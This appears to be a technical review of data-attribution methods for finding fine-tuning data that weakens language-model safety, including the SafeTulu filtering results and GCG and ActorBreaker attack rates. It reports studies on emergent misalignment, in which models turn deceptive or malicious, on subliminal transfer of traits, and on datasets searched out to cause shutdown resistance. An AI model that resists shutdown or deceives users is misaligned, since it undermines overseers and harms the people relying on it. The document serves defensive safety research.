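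If fine-tuning for safety behaves the same way, a single run may not give a stable estimate of the damage one example does, even though it can for a type of example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining an example's influence by its effect on the whole range of models that a dataset could produce. An example might then matter because it makes an unsafe outcome more likely in some runs, even if the average barely changes.

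In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence scores could find relevant training sentences, not whether they predict exact effects. They removed every sentence with a certain grammatical feature or fact from the training data and retrained small models from scratch, to confirm that the related ability depended on those sentences. On average the scores did find them, but success varied widely. Up to 86% of the top ten results had the target feature for one kind of grammar, compared with at most 35% for facts. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest of the three influence methods. Many top results for facts were very short fragments, which they attributed to scaling every gradient to the same length. SQSD also scales its updates, though to stop short responses from dominating, so its rankings are worth checking for the same problem.

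There is some direct evidence that gradient scores can help with safety. Quirke and colleagues describe an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Removing the data that a gradient method identified as responsible reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering with the safety classifier WildGuard, and sometimes more. This result again applies to a group of examples, not to individual ones.

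### Testing SQSD one example at a time

MAGIC could provide the single-example check that the S1 to S5 test lacks. It needs one backward pass for each quantity it predicts, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. The average loss on a set of harmful answers minus the average loss on refusals is a single quantity, so one pass would give the effect of every training example on it. Separate passes for 550 prompts would take far too much compute, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) is an attempt to reduce the compute needed for many predictions.

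Researchers could do this for a fine-tuning run on 5,000 Dolly examples, confirm the values by removing random subsets and retraining, and then compute their correlation with the scores from SQSD, LARF and the reward model. The run might have to be short, because Lee and colleagues found that MAGIC's predictions broke down over long stretches of training. Researchers would also need to repeat the run with several seeds and average the results to see whether individual examples have a consistent effect. If they don't, no score could rank them reliably, and SQSD should score groups of examples instead.

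## Do scores computed on one model hold for another?

SQSD needs three preparatory training runs for every model it scores data for. A developer could avoid most of that work by scoring a dataset once, on a small or convenient model, and reusing the ranking for other models. This helps only if the examples that damage one model also damage the others, which was mostly true in five tests by Wang and colleagues. Experiments on more unusual kinds of damage have been less successful, and in one of them, changing the reference answers reversed the ranking.

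### Five tests of a borrowed ranking

Each test uses SQSD scores computed in one set-up to pick the five groups, S1 to S5, for fine-tuning a target model in another. All the scores use the BeaverTails danger direction. For two of the targets, Wang and colleagues also computed scores on the target itself, so the table includes those results for comparison.

| Target model and data | Scores from | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
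|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.55% | 27.27% | 6.55% | 3.82% | 1.64% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | Qwen3-8B | 50.91% | 19.09% | 18.73% | 7.27% | 3.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Dolly | Qwen3-8B | 79.64% | 71.09% | 33.64% | 28.36% | 28.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Dolly | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.82% | 57.27% | 37.45% | 5.27% | 4.73% |
| Qwen3-14B, Dolly | Qwen3-8B | 55.09% | 22.18% | 9.82% | 9.82% | 7.09% |
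| Qwen3-32B, Dolly | Qwen3-8B | 28.91% | 9.82% | 8.00% | 2.55% | 2.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning, Dolly | Qwen3-8B, LoRA | 10.73% | 7.82% | 5.27% | 3.82% | 2.55% |

ASR fell from each group to the next in four of the five tests. In the fifth, on Qwen3-14B, groups S3 and S4 tied. Wang and colleagues report a fall at every step in all five, but the tie hardly matters because chance would rarely produce an order this consistent.

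For Qwen3-8B on Alpaca, scores computed on Llama worked almost as well as Qwen's own. The gap between S1 and S5 was 41 points with Llama's scores, compared with 48 with Qwen's. Llama's scores also separated the middle of the ranking more clearly, with S2 and S3 differing by more than 20 percentage points, compared with two harmful answers out of 550 with Qwen's scores.

Transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.1 was only half successful. The Dolly examples that Qwen's scores ranked most harmful damaged Llama as much as those picked by Llama's own scores, to within one answer. But after training on the 1,000 examples that Qwen's scores ranked safest, Llama answered 154 of the 550 harmful prompts (28%), compared with 26 when its own scores chose the examples. A developer could therefore have used Qwen's scores to remove very damaging data from Dolly, but not to select a safe training set for Llama.

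The success on Alpaca may be weak evidence that Llama's scores can identify safe examples, because most Alpaca data did Qwen3-8B little harm. When the text-only reward model ranked the same dataset, all four groups below the top one had an ASR under 10%. Llama's scores therefore only had to put the damaging examples near the top for almost any of the rest to look safe. Llama 3.1 is easier to damage with Dolly, so finding safe examples for it is a harder test, and scores computed on another model failed it.

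Fine-tuning on familiar answers changes a model little, which could explain the failure. Some Dolly answers may be familiar to Qwen but new to Llama, in which case Qwen's gradients would understate their effect on Llama. Wang and colleagues could have checked this by comparing the two models' scores for each example, but they don't report how well the scores agree.

A text-only reward model, which takes little compute and whose ranking doesn't depend on the target model, separates S1 from S5 almost as well as SQSD scores computed on a different model. Its S1–S5 gaps in these two settings average 45.6 points, against 46.3 for SQSD. SQSD still orders the groups between the extremes better, but it loses most of its advantage in finding the most damaging examples when its scores come from a different model.

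### Larger models and full fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues didn't compute scores on Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B, so nobody knows how much better those models' own scores would work. The S1–S5 gap shrinks as the target model gets larger, from 69 points on Qwen3-8B to 48 on the 14B model and 27 on the 32B model. The scores may be less accurate on models less similar to the one that produced them, or the larger models may lose less safety whatever they train on. Training each model on a random 1,000 Dolly examples would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

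Some general evidence suggests that data affects small and large models in similar ways. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets and measured their losses on six tests. The datasets that were better for models with 57 million parameters were mostly also better for models with 760 million, even though the smaller models used 175 times less compute. The match was weaker on two question-answering tests for the smallest models, which had 40 million parameters.

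Khaddaj and colleagues also calculated influence estimates on image classifiers and used them to predict how the largest classifier would respond to changes in its training data. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.21 with estimates from the largest model and at least 0.19 with estimates from smaller ones, including some that were 1,000 times smaller. This is less impressive because the largest model's own estimates weren't very accurate, so a small model could easily match them. The classifiers also had no safety training to lose. Still, going from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters is a modest step by comparison, and these results give no reason to expect scores to stop working across it.

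The test of full fine-tuning is the weakest of the five. Harmful answers fell from 59 in S1 to 14 in S5, more than sampling error would produce, but by the same calculation, sampling error could explain each of the four steps in between. Some of the difference could also come from the random seed.

The training was also mild. Wang and colleagues used a tenth of their LoRA learning rate, as full fine-tuning usually requires, and training on even the riskiest group raised ASR to only 10.73%. The test therefore doesn't show whether LoRA scores would predict the much larger safety losses that Guo and colleagues found under full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tried no other change of training method, and each of their five tests used a single dataset.

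### Insecure code and broadly harmful behaviour

Reddy and colleagues studied a less direct connection between training data and harm, called emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behaviour in unrelated situations. The best-known example, described by Betley and colleagues in 2025, is training on insecure code. The prompts don't ask for security flaws and the answers contain nothing harmful outside programming, but the trained model may give malicious advice or deceive the user. Training on secure code doesn't have this effect.

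Reddy and colleagues asked whether gradients reveal the connection. They used two models that other researchers had already misaligned with insecure code, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and one on Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. The test had four steps:

1. Ask each misaligned model questions that have nothing to do with code, and keep only the answers that are clearly misaligned.
2. Compute a compressed gradient for each of those answers.
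3. Do the same for 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones.
4. Score each code example by the average similarity of its gradient to those of the harmful answers.

Reddy and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They then repeated the test with gradients from the models before the insecure-code training, and with the two models' harmful answers swapped.

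| Model that computes the gradients | Its own family's harmful answers | The other family's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, after insecure-code training | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Mistral, before | 0.431 | 0.502 |
| Qwen, after insecure-code training | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Qwen, before | 0.552 | 0.535 |

The misaligned Mistral separates insecure code from secure code well, and it does nearly as well with Qwen's harmful answers as with its own. The misaligned Qwen does only slightly better than chance with its own answers. With Mistral's answers, its AUC drops to 0.247, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Secure code then scores higher than insecure code about three times out of four, so a filter that deleted the highest-scoring examples would delete mostly secure code.

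Part of the problem may be that the score uses only harmful references, which also made He and colleagues' rankings unreliable. If Mistral's answers differ from Qwen's in length or style, similarity to them may reflect that difference instead of the harm. Subtracting the similarity to Mistral's harmless answers would be an obvious thing to try.

The high figure for Mistral needs a further control. Both misaligned models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones. Training on an example changes its gradient, so the score may partly distinguish familiar code from unfamiliar code. Testing the models on insecure code they had never seen would settle this.

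The swap also differs from Wang and colleagues' transfer tests because it changes the reference answers but keeps the same model for computing gradients. Insecure code misaligned both models, so a good score should rank it highest whichever model a developer wants to protect. On that reading, a developer screening data for Qwen would do better with the misaligned Mistral's gradients (0.832, using Qwen's answers) than with Qwen's own (0.604). Using another model's gradients could therefore help here, but only if the developer knew which model to choose.

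### Scoring before the damage is done

Most developers want to screen data before they train on it, but the results from the original models are discouraging. The AUC was 0.431 for Mistral, which is slightly worse than chance, and 0.552 for Qwen, which is close to chance.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of secure and insecure examples, and the scores for each group follow a bell curve of the same width. With an AUC of 0.552, deleting the highest-scoring fifth of the data would remove about 23% of the insecure examples and 17% of the secure ones, which is hardly better than deleting at random. With an AUC of 0.865, the same deletion would remove about 37% of the insecure examples and 3% of the secure ones.

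A larger scoring model doesn't reliably fix this. Reddy and colleagues repeated the test on original Qwen2.5-Coder models of five sizes:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.507 |
| 3 billion | 0.549 |
| 7 billion | 0.573 |
| 14 billion | 0.590 |
| 32 billion | 0.552 |

With 6,000 examples of each kind, the standard error is about 0.005, so the rise up to 14 billion parameters and the fall at 32 billion are probably not just noise from the choice of code examples. Even the best of these models ranks a pair correctly only 59% of the time.

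One workaround is to fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on the suspect data, check whether it starts to misbehave, and use its harmful answers and gradients to trace the cause. This takes an extra training run, but SQSD already needs a pilot run to find its starting checkpoint. Wang and colleagues' pilots used Dolly or Alpaca, which would not reveal the effects of insecure code. A pilot on the suspect data might, but if only a little of that data is insecure code, the copy may not become misaligned enough to trace the cause.

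These results seem to conflict with Reddy and colleagues' own success in filtering, where gradients from an ordinary 0.6-billion-parameter model helped protect models from other families. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and, say, deceptive advice is less direct than the link between ordinary training data and unsafe answers, so it depends more on the particular model and its state. This is plausible because the original models have no training that connects bad code with bad advice, and the connection may form only as fine-tuning proceeds.

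### Traits that pass only between related models

Fine-tuning data can change a model's behavior even without flaws like those a programmer could find in insecure code. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those numbers, and the student began to prefer owls too. The method could also transmit misalignment. The transfer occurred mainly when the teacher and student came from the same original model.

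Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for that restriction. Telling a model to love cats shifts its activations by a roughly constant amount. They estimate this shift by averaging over many prompts x:

v_teacher = average of [h(cat instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

where h is the model's activation. The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student that starts as the same model can predict those numbers better by learning a similar shift, and the shift brings the love of cats with it. When Blank and colleagues removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, students trained on the result acquired almost none of the preference.

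Models represent cats differently, so a shift that represents "cats" in one model generally won't help it predict another model's numbers. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on ten traits. Adding a model's own vector for a trait improved its predictions of text it had written under that trait's influence. But adding OLMo's vector for the same trait made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

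Gradients from an unrelated model could therefore look harmless on data that would change the model a developer intends to train. Even gradients from the right model might not reveal the effect. Blank and colleagues found that the gradient's component along v_teacher is consistent but small, and that a few LoRA parameters with very large gradients outweigh it. Students acquired the trait with Adam, which evens out those differences, but not with plain gradient descent. SQSD scores examples by the plain gradient step. Dividing each module's update by its length wouldn't help if the very large gradients are in the same module as the signal.

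Subliminal learning also depends heavily on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at different LoRA ranks on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 1.0% after training at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning removed the effect for the animals they tested, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. The system prompt, the standing instruction placed before every conversation, also mattered. When Nief and colleagues left out the one they had used in training, the rank-32 model's figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

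A score computed for LoRA may not hold for full fine-tuning, although SQSD's ranking of examples did in one mild test. In subliminal learning, two LoRA runs with different ranks can give very different results on the same data.

### When a borrowed score should work

A shared origin isn't always necessary. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used a small model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, to score about 740,000 preference pairs, each a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. They gave the model an instruction to be evil, or in another run to be extremely sycophantic, and measured how much this raised its preference for the answer the dataset preferred:

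score = [log p(preferred | instruction) − log p(rejected | instruction)] − [log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)]

If the instruction raises the preferred answer's lead in log-probability from 1.0 to 1.5, the pair's score is 0.5. After the scores were adjusted for length, the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs were used in DPO training of the small model and four unrelated ones, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on these pairs increased the chosen trait compared with both the original models and models trained on random pairs.

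This risk score was computed on one model and identified harmful data for others. It resembles the quantity behind SQSD, which is the difference between an example's loss under a safety-trained model and under a harm-trained one, but it uses an instruction instead of harmful training and needs no gradients. The experiment tested only the highest-scoring pairs, so it doesn't show whether the lowest-scoring ones would have been safe for the other models.

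The data probably explain the difference from the number sequences. Preference datasets cover many subjects, and an evil instruction may favour answers whose wording or attitude most models interpret similarly. Three-digit numbers can carry little except one model's quirks. Hu, Koyejo and Potts note that earlier work also found transfer between different models when the prompts covered many topics.

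In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on a larger scale. They searched for small, ordinary-looking datasets that cause an unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. One of their search methods rewards a training example for how much a training step on it would raise the probability of answers showing the behaviour relative to neutral answers. This is close to bi-directional anchoring, but used to create harmful data instead of removing it. The search produced 6,575 datasets, all selected for their effect on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and many also worked on models of other families and sizes.

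The side effects were hard, but not impossible, to predict from the text. Machine-learning researchers were tested on 64 of the datasets. In 63% of trials, they identified a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model did so in 86% of trials. This suggests that the effects didn't depend entirely on the quirks of the small model, since another model would then have had little chance of predicting them by reading the data.

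These findings suggest that scores computed on one model should hold for another when the damage comes from the meaning or manner of the responses, such as a habit of doing whatever the user asks, because most chat models learn similar things from such text. The scores should be less reliable for judging that an example is safe, since that also depends on what the target model already knows and how easily fine-tuning weakens its refusals. For emergent misalignment, the model's state seems to matter more than its family, and a score computed before training may fail on any model. For subliminal learning from narrow data, a score from an unrelated model should fail almost completely.

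Data written by another language model therefore needs extra care when that model and the one being trained share an origin, which is common when companies train new models on the output of old ones. If the data is narrow, such as numbers or code, a low score from an unrelated model is weak evidence of safety. For ordinary instruction data, a developer could check a ranking computed on another model with two short training runs on the target model, one on the lowest-scoring examples and one on a random group of the same size. Similar attack success rates would suggest that the scores had failed to find data that is safe for the target model.

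## Filtering a training set of nearly a million examples

Reddy and colleagues ran the largest practical test of using one model's ranking to filter training data for others. They used gradients from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to score all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public dataset for turning language models into assistants. They then deleted the fifth of the data that most resembled unsafe answers and trained four larger models on the rest. All four were harder to attack than the same models trained on the full dataset, though many attacks still succeeded.

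### Why full gradients take too much space

For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a full gradient takes 1.2 gigabytes per example at two bytes per entry, or about 1.1 petabytes for Tulu 3. A developer can avoid storing the gradients by comparing each one with the average gradient of the reference answers and then discarding it. But the developer would then have to compute every gradient again to try different reference answers or look for a different problem, such as flattery.

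Reddy and colleagues instead compress each gradient so that it is small enough to store. Their SimpleLoRIF simplifies the method in *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), which traces a model's outputs back to its training data.

### From millions of numbers to 64

For each token, a layer receives a list of activations x. The backward pass produces a second list, δ, which says how the loss changes as each of the layer's outputs changes. The gradient for the layer's weight matrix is the sum over tokens

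G = Σ δₜxₜᵀ

where the entry in row i and column j of δxᵀ is δᵢxⱼ. If the matrix has 1,024 rows and 3,072 columns, G has 3.1 million entries, even though each token contributes only two fairly short lists.

SimpleLoRIF first shrinks each x to 32 numbers by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, and does the same to each δ with a second fixed random matrix. It then multiplies the shortened lists and adds up the products as before. The result is a 32 × 32 matrix M with 1,024 entries, and the program never has to build G. Random projections preserve dot products on average, so two gradients that point in similar directions usually still do after compression. Each layer's result is noisy, but some of the noise cancels when the method adds up many layers.

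The second step approximates M by the product of two lists, M ≈ uvᵀ. This is called a rank-1 factorisation. Since u and v have 32 entries each, the method stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

To compare a training example with an unsafe answer, SimpleLoRIF multiplies two dot products for each layer and adds the results:

similarity = Σ (u·u′)(v·v′)

This gives exactly the same result as rebuilding the two rank-1 matrices and taking their inner product. Suppose u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1) for the training example, and u′ = (2, 1) and v′ = (1, −1) for the unsafe answer. The training example's matrix has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and the unsafe answer's matrix has rows (2, −2) and (1, −1). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 6 − 2 + 6 − 2 = 8. The shortcut also gives 8, because u·u′ = 4 and v·v′ = 2. With lists of 32 numbers, the shortcut needs 65 multiplications instead of 1,024.

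The shortcut is exact, but the factorisation before it discards much of the compressed gradient. Li, Le and colleagues found that the rank-1 version keeps 30% to 39% of the gradient's squared length for GPT2-small and OLMo-3-7B, and 55% to 74% for the much larger Apertus-70B. They accept the loss because it frees space for a larger projection, which improved their results more than a more detailed factorisation did. On OLMo-3-7B, making each side of the projected matrix eight times as long roughly doubled their measure of quality. Reddy and colleagues kept the small 32 × 32 version because size made little difference in their tests on mathematics questions.

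### Stopping after four blocks

The backward pass runs from the model's output towards its input, so a program that needs gradients only for the last few blocks of layers can stop early. SimpleLoRIF uses the last four blocks. If it covers the seven main weight matrices in each block, it stores 1,792 numbers per example, and all of Tulu 3 fits in about 3.4 gigabytes.

Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks after training a model on mathematics and testing how well gradient similarity to the training data predicted which test questions the model had newly learned to answer. The AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and using six or eight added little. They report a speed-up of 91.53%. If that means 91.53% less time, the shorter backward pass can't be the only reason, because skipping it would save only two-thirds of the computation. Larger batches probably helped, since the program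 no longer has to hold activations for the whole network in memory.

An AUC of 0.684 is modest, and nobody knows whether the blocks that work best for mathematics also work best for safety. Earlier evidence is divided on which layers refusals depend on most. Guo and colleagues found that the final layer had the most influence, which supports SimpleLoRIF's choice, but LARF's search picked layers near the middle of the network.

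### Dropping the curvature correction

LoRIF's original score includes a version of the Hessian correction from influence functions, which gives less weight to directions that many training gradients share. If σ² measures how much of the training gradients lies along some direction, the score multiplies the overlap in that direction by

1/(λ + σ²)

where λ is a constant that prevents division by zero. SimpleLoRIF gives every direction the same weight. Reddy and colleagues argue that the correction is unnecessary because they use the scores only to rank examples, and don't need to predict how much the loss would change.

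The correction can change the ranking, so this argument doesn't work. Take λ = 1, a common direction with σ² = 99 and a rare direction with σ² = 0. Example A overlaps with an unsafe answer by 10 along the common direction, and example B by 2 along the rare one. The correction lowers A's score from 10 to 0.1 and leaves B's at 2. A's overlap might come from something as ordinary as punctuation or polite phrasing, in which case B is the one to remove.

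Li, Le and colleagues found that the correction can make the scores much more accurate. They retrained GPT2-small on random halves of its data and compared the actual changes in loss with the changes the scores predicted. The rank correlation was 0.31 with the correction and 0.06 without it. For the fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B, they took one extra training step on the highest-ranked examples and measured how much more probable the test answer became. The average rise was 0.55% with the correction and 0.41% without it, a much smaller difference. SimpleLoRIF divides by the length of each gradient, which the uncorrected scores in these tests did not, and this may recover some of the accuracy lost by leaving out the correction.

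Computing time isn't a strong reason to drop the correction either. For 2.2 million examples and OLMo-3-7B, computing the gradients took 67.5 hours on one GPU, while preparing the correction took two minutes at the smallest setting. Testing SimpleLoRIF with and without the correction on Tulu 3 would add little computation beyond the extra fine-tuning runs.

Li, Le and colleagues also checked the fuller version of LoRIF against actual retraining, which is rare in this field. They trained GPT2-small 2,550 times on about 1,000 examples, leaving out one of 50 chosen examples at a time and averaging over 50 seeds. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured leave-one-out effects on loss. That version used the correction and a rank-32 factorisation, so we can't infer SimpleLoRIF's accuracy from this result.

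### What IF-Guide found with curvature

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, kept a curvature correction when they looked for training text that makes a model toxic. In their first attempt, which was close to an ordinary filter, they ranked documents by their estimated influence on toxic completions, deleted the highest-ranked ones and trained the small model Pythia-160M from scratch on the rest. Deleting up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half lowered it by 33% but also made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

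The correction was therefore not enough to make a good filter. Coalson and colleagues got much better results after three changes. They subtracted each text's influence on non-toxic completions, much as bi-directional anchoring subtracts similarity to refusals. They scored single tokens instead of whole documents, because a long document may contain only one toxic sentence. Finally, they trained the model to make the worst 2% of tokens less probable instead of deleting them.

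With these changes, the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic completion from Pythia-1B in 25 attempts fell from 59% to 6.5%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 18.7 to 22.2. Replacing the documents that a toxicity classifier flagged lowered the share of such prompts only to 36%. Scoring a billion tokens on an H100 took 145 hours with Llama-3.2-1B, but 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M and some other time-saving changes.

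SimpleLoRIF scores whole examples, deletes them and uses only unsafe answers as references, so it has none of these three features. Toxic language is a different problem from lost refusals, so IF-Guide's early failure doesn't mean SimpleLoRIF should fail too, but it suggests obvious improvements to try.

### How Reddy and colleagues built SafeTulu

The reference answers were 43,469 unsafe responses from the SafeRLHF dataset. Reddy and colleagues sorted them into clusters by gradient and scored each Tulu 3 example by its average similarity to the responses in the closest cluster. An example can therefore score high by resembling one kind of unsafe answer, even if it is unlike the others. Averaging over all the unsafe answers could hide such a match.

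Computing the gradients with Qwen3 0.6B took 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Reddy and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20%, or about 188,000 examples, and called the rest SafeTulu. Because the score doesn't subtract similarity to refusals, it may rate refusals of harmful requests as harmful, as a gradient method did in Jiao and colleagues' tests. The filter did remove about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 that deal with harmful requests.

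Reddy and colleagues compared SafeTulu with the full dataset and with three datasets made by removing 20% in other ways: at random, with the LLM judge Qwen 3 8B, and with He and colleagues' gradient score. They changed the gradient score in one way that may matter, because their safe references were responses labelled safe in SafeRLHF, which don't have to be refusals. They trained each model on each dataset with three random seeds.

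### Results under attack

The main test used GCG, an automated attack that requires access to the model's weights. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) and its standard error over the three seeds.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% ± 0.7 | 38.0% ± 1.5 | 48.3% ± 0.3 | 11.7% ± 0.3 |
| Random removal | 52.0% ± 2.1 | 40.0% ± 0.6 | 48.0% ± 1.0 | 9.7% ± 0.7 |
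| LLM judge | 47.3% ± 1.2 | 39.0% ± 1.6 | 46.3% ± 2.3 | 8.7% ± 0.7 |
| He and colleagues' score | 46.3% ± 2.6 | 35.3% ± 2.0 | 49.0% ± 1.2 | 9.3% ± 0.7 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% ± 1.5 | 30.3% ± 0.3 | 41.3% ± 2.4 | 7.0% ± 0.6 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest ASR for every model. The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is relative to the ASR with the full dataset. For Qwen, the ASR fell by 10.7 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B had a larger relative fall, about 40%, but it started from a much lower ASR, and random removal alone accounted for two of its 4.7 points.

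Some of the comparisons are close. SafeTulu's lead over the judge is 5.0 points on Olmo, with a standard error of about 3.3, and 1.7 points on Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard error of about 0.9. The consistency across four models is more convincing than any one of these differences. But all four were trained on the same filtered dataset, so the three seeds don't measure how much the filtering would vary with other reference answers, only how much the training varies.

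SafeTulu also gave the lowest ASR on ActorBreaker, an attack spread over several turns of conversation, but the improvements over the full dataset were smaller.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 43.0% | 42.7% | 47.0% | 41.7% |
| Random removal | 41.7% | 43.3% | 46.0% | 43.7% |
| LLM judge | 39.7% | 41.7% | 45.7% | 43.3% |
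| He and colleagues' score | 42.0% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 41.3% |
| SafeTulu | 36.3% | 39.7% | 43.3% | 37.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B resisted GCG far better than the small models did, but it was about as vulnerable as they were to ActorBreaker, which still got it to comply more than a third of the time after filtering. Reddy and colleagues think their version of ActorBreaker was weaker than the original because they ran it with a smaller model, so the true figures may be higher.

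Both tests use only attacks, so they measure something slightly different from the earlier experiments, which mostly gave the models plain harmful requests. Reddy and colleagues don't report the ASR before fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that SafeTulu produces a safer model than Tulu 3 does, but not how much of the damage it prevents, or whether training on Tulu 3 made these models less safe at all.

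All six authors list DatologyAI, a data-curation company, as an affiliation, so they have a commercial interest in showing that filtering works. They released SafeTulu, which lets others check the results.

### Effects on ability

A filter could make a model safer by making it less capable or making it refuse everything. The next table compares SafeTulu with random removal, because Qwen's results on the full dataset varied widely between seeds (the standard error on school mathematics was 8.2 points).

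| Test | Qwen, random | Qwen, SafeTulu | Llama 8B, random | Llama 8B, SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 21.3% | 22.4% | 31.1% | 31.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 45.2% | 46.1% | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 52.8% | 58.1% | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH 500) | 31.2% | 32.7% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 40.4% | 40.2% | 55.4% | 55.2% |
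| Medicine (MedQA) | 28.1% | 27.1% | 45.6% | 45.9% |
| Harmless requests refused (ORBench) | 69.7% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 66.5% |

The filter did not obviously harm the models' abilities. Its effect on refusals of harmless requests is less clear. Compared with the full dataset, SafeTulu lowered these refusals slightly in three models and raised them slightly in Olmo. Compared with random removal, it raised them in three of the four models, most in Llama 3.2 1B, from 61.6% to 67.1%. Some of that model's extra safety may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

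### How much to remove

Reddy and colleagues repeated the GCG test on Llama 3.2 1B with different amounts of data removed.

| Share removed | LLM judge | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% ± 1.5 | 38.0% ± 1.5 |
| 5% | 36.3% ± 1.9 | 35.0% ± 1.5 |
| 10% | 35.0% ± 1.5 | 33.7% ± 1.2 |
| 20% | 39.0% ± 1.6 | 30.3% ± 0.3 |
| 40% | 43.0% ± 2.5 | 39.0% ± 0.6 |

At 5% and 10%, the two filters' results are too close to tell apart. SimpleLoRIF has a clear advantage at 20%, the amount used in the main experiment, but by that point the judge's filter has stopped helping. Comparing each method at its best setting reduces SimpleLoRIF's lead on this model from 8.7 points to 4.7.

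The judge's decline probably comes from tied scores. It gives only whole-number scores from 0 to 5, and ties are broken at random when choosing which examples to remove. At the 20% setting, it removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven quite different subsets, covering mathematics, programming, science and tables. Random tie-breaking would produce such similar rates if the judge gave nearly all of these examples its safest score. On that assumption, it flagged only about 5% of Tulu 3, and nearly three-quarters of the data it removed was chosen at random, which would explain why its results at 20% are so close to those of random removal. Reddy and colleagues instead interpret the similar rates for mathematics as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content. A text-only score with finer gradations, such as the reward model in Wang and colleagues' experiments, would be a fairer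 comparison.

SimpleLoRIF's own reversal at 40% is harder to explain. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the filter starts to remove data that supports safety, which is plausible given how much of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix it had already removed at 20%. Losing so much data could also raise ASR regardless of which examples are removed, since removing a random 20% raised this model's ASR slightly. Removing a random 40% would help distinguish these explanations.

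The best amount could be anywhere between 10% and 40%, and it may differ for another model or dataset, so copying the 20% would be risky. A developer would do better to test the fine-tuned model and adjust the threshold, as GradShield does.

These experiments also provide little evidence about the low-risk end of the ranking, because every filtered model was trained on everything below the cutoff. Nobody trained a model on only the lowest-scoring fifth, so it isn't clear whether SimpleLoRIF can identify safe data or only remove some of the most damaging data. Reddy and colleagues provide a tool for filtering the dataset at other cutoffs, which should make this easier to test.

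### Whether large-scale filtering needs gradients

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines the 378,000 preference pairs that OLMo 2 7B's developers used for DPO. This training made the model comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, when the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The researchers computed a direction from the activations of compliant and refusing answers, ranked the pairs by how closely they matched it, and retrained the model without the top 30,000. Harmful responses fell by 63%, more than when the researchers ranked the pairs with an LLM judge or a version of the gradient method LESS, although those two methods did better when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs.

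Scoring the pairs took 12 H100-hours with activations and 128 with gradients. SimpleLoRIF, which also uses gradients, took only about eight for more than twice as many examples, though on a much smaller model and with one response per example instead of two. Compute is therefore less of an obstacle to using gradients than Goodfire's comparison suggests, but SimpleLoRIF wasn't part of that comparison, so its accuracy on this task is unknown.

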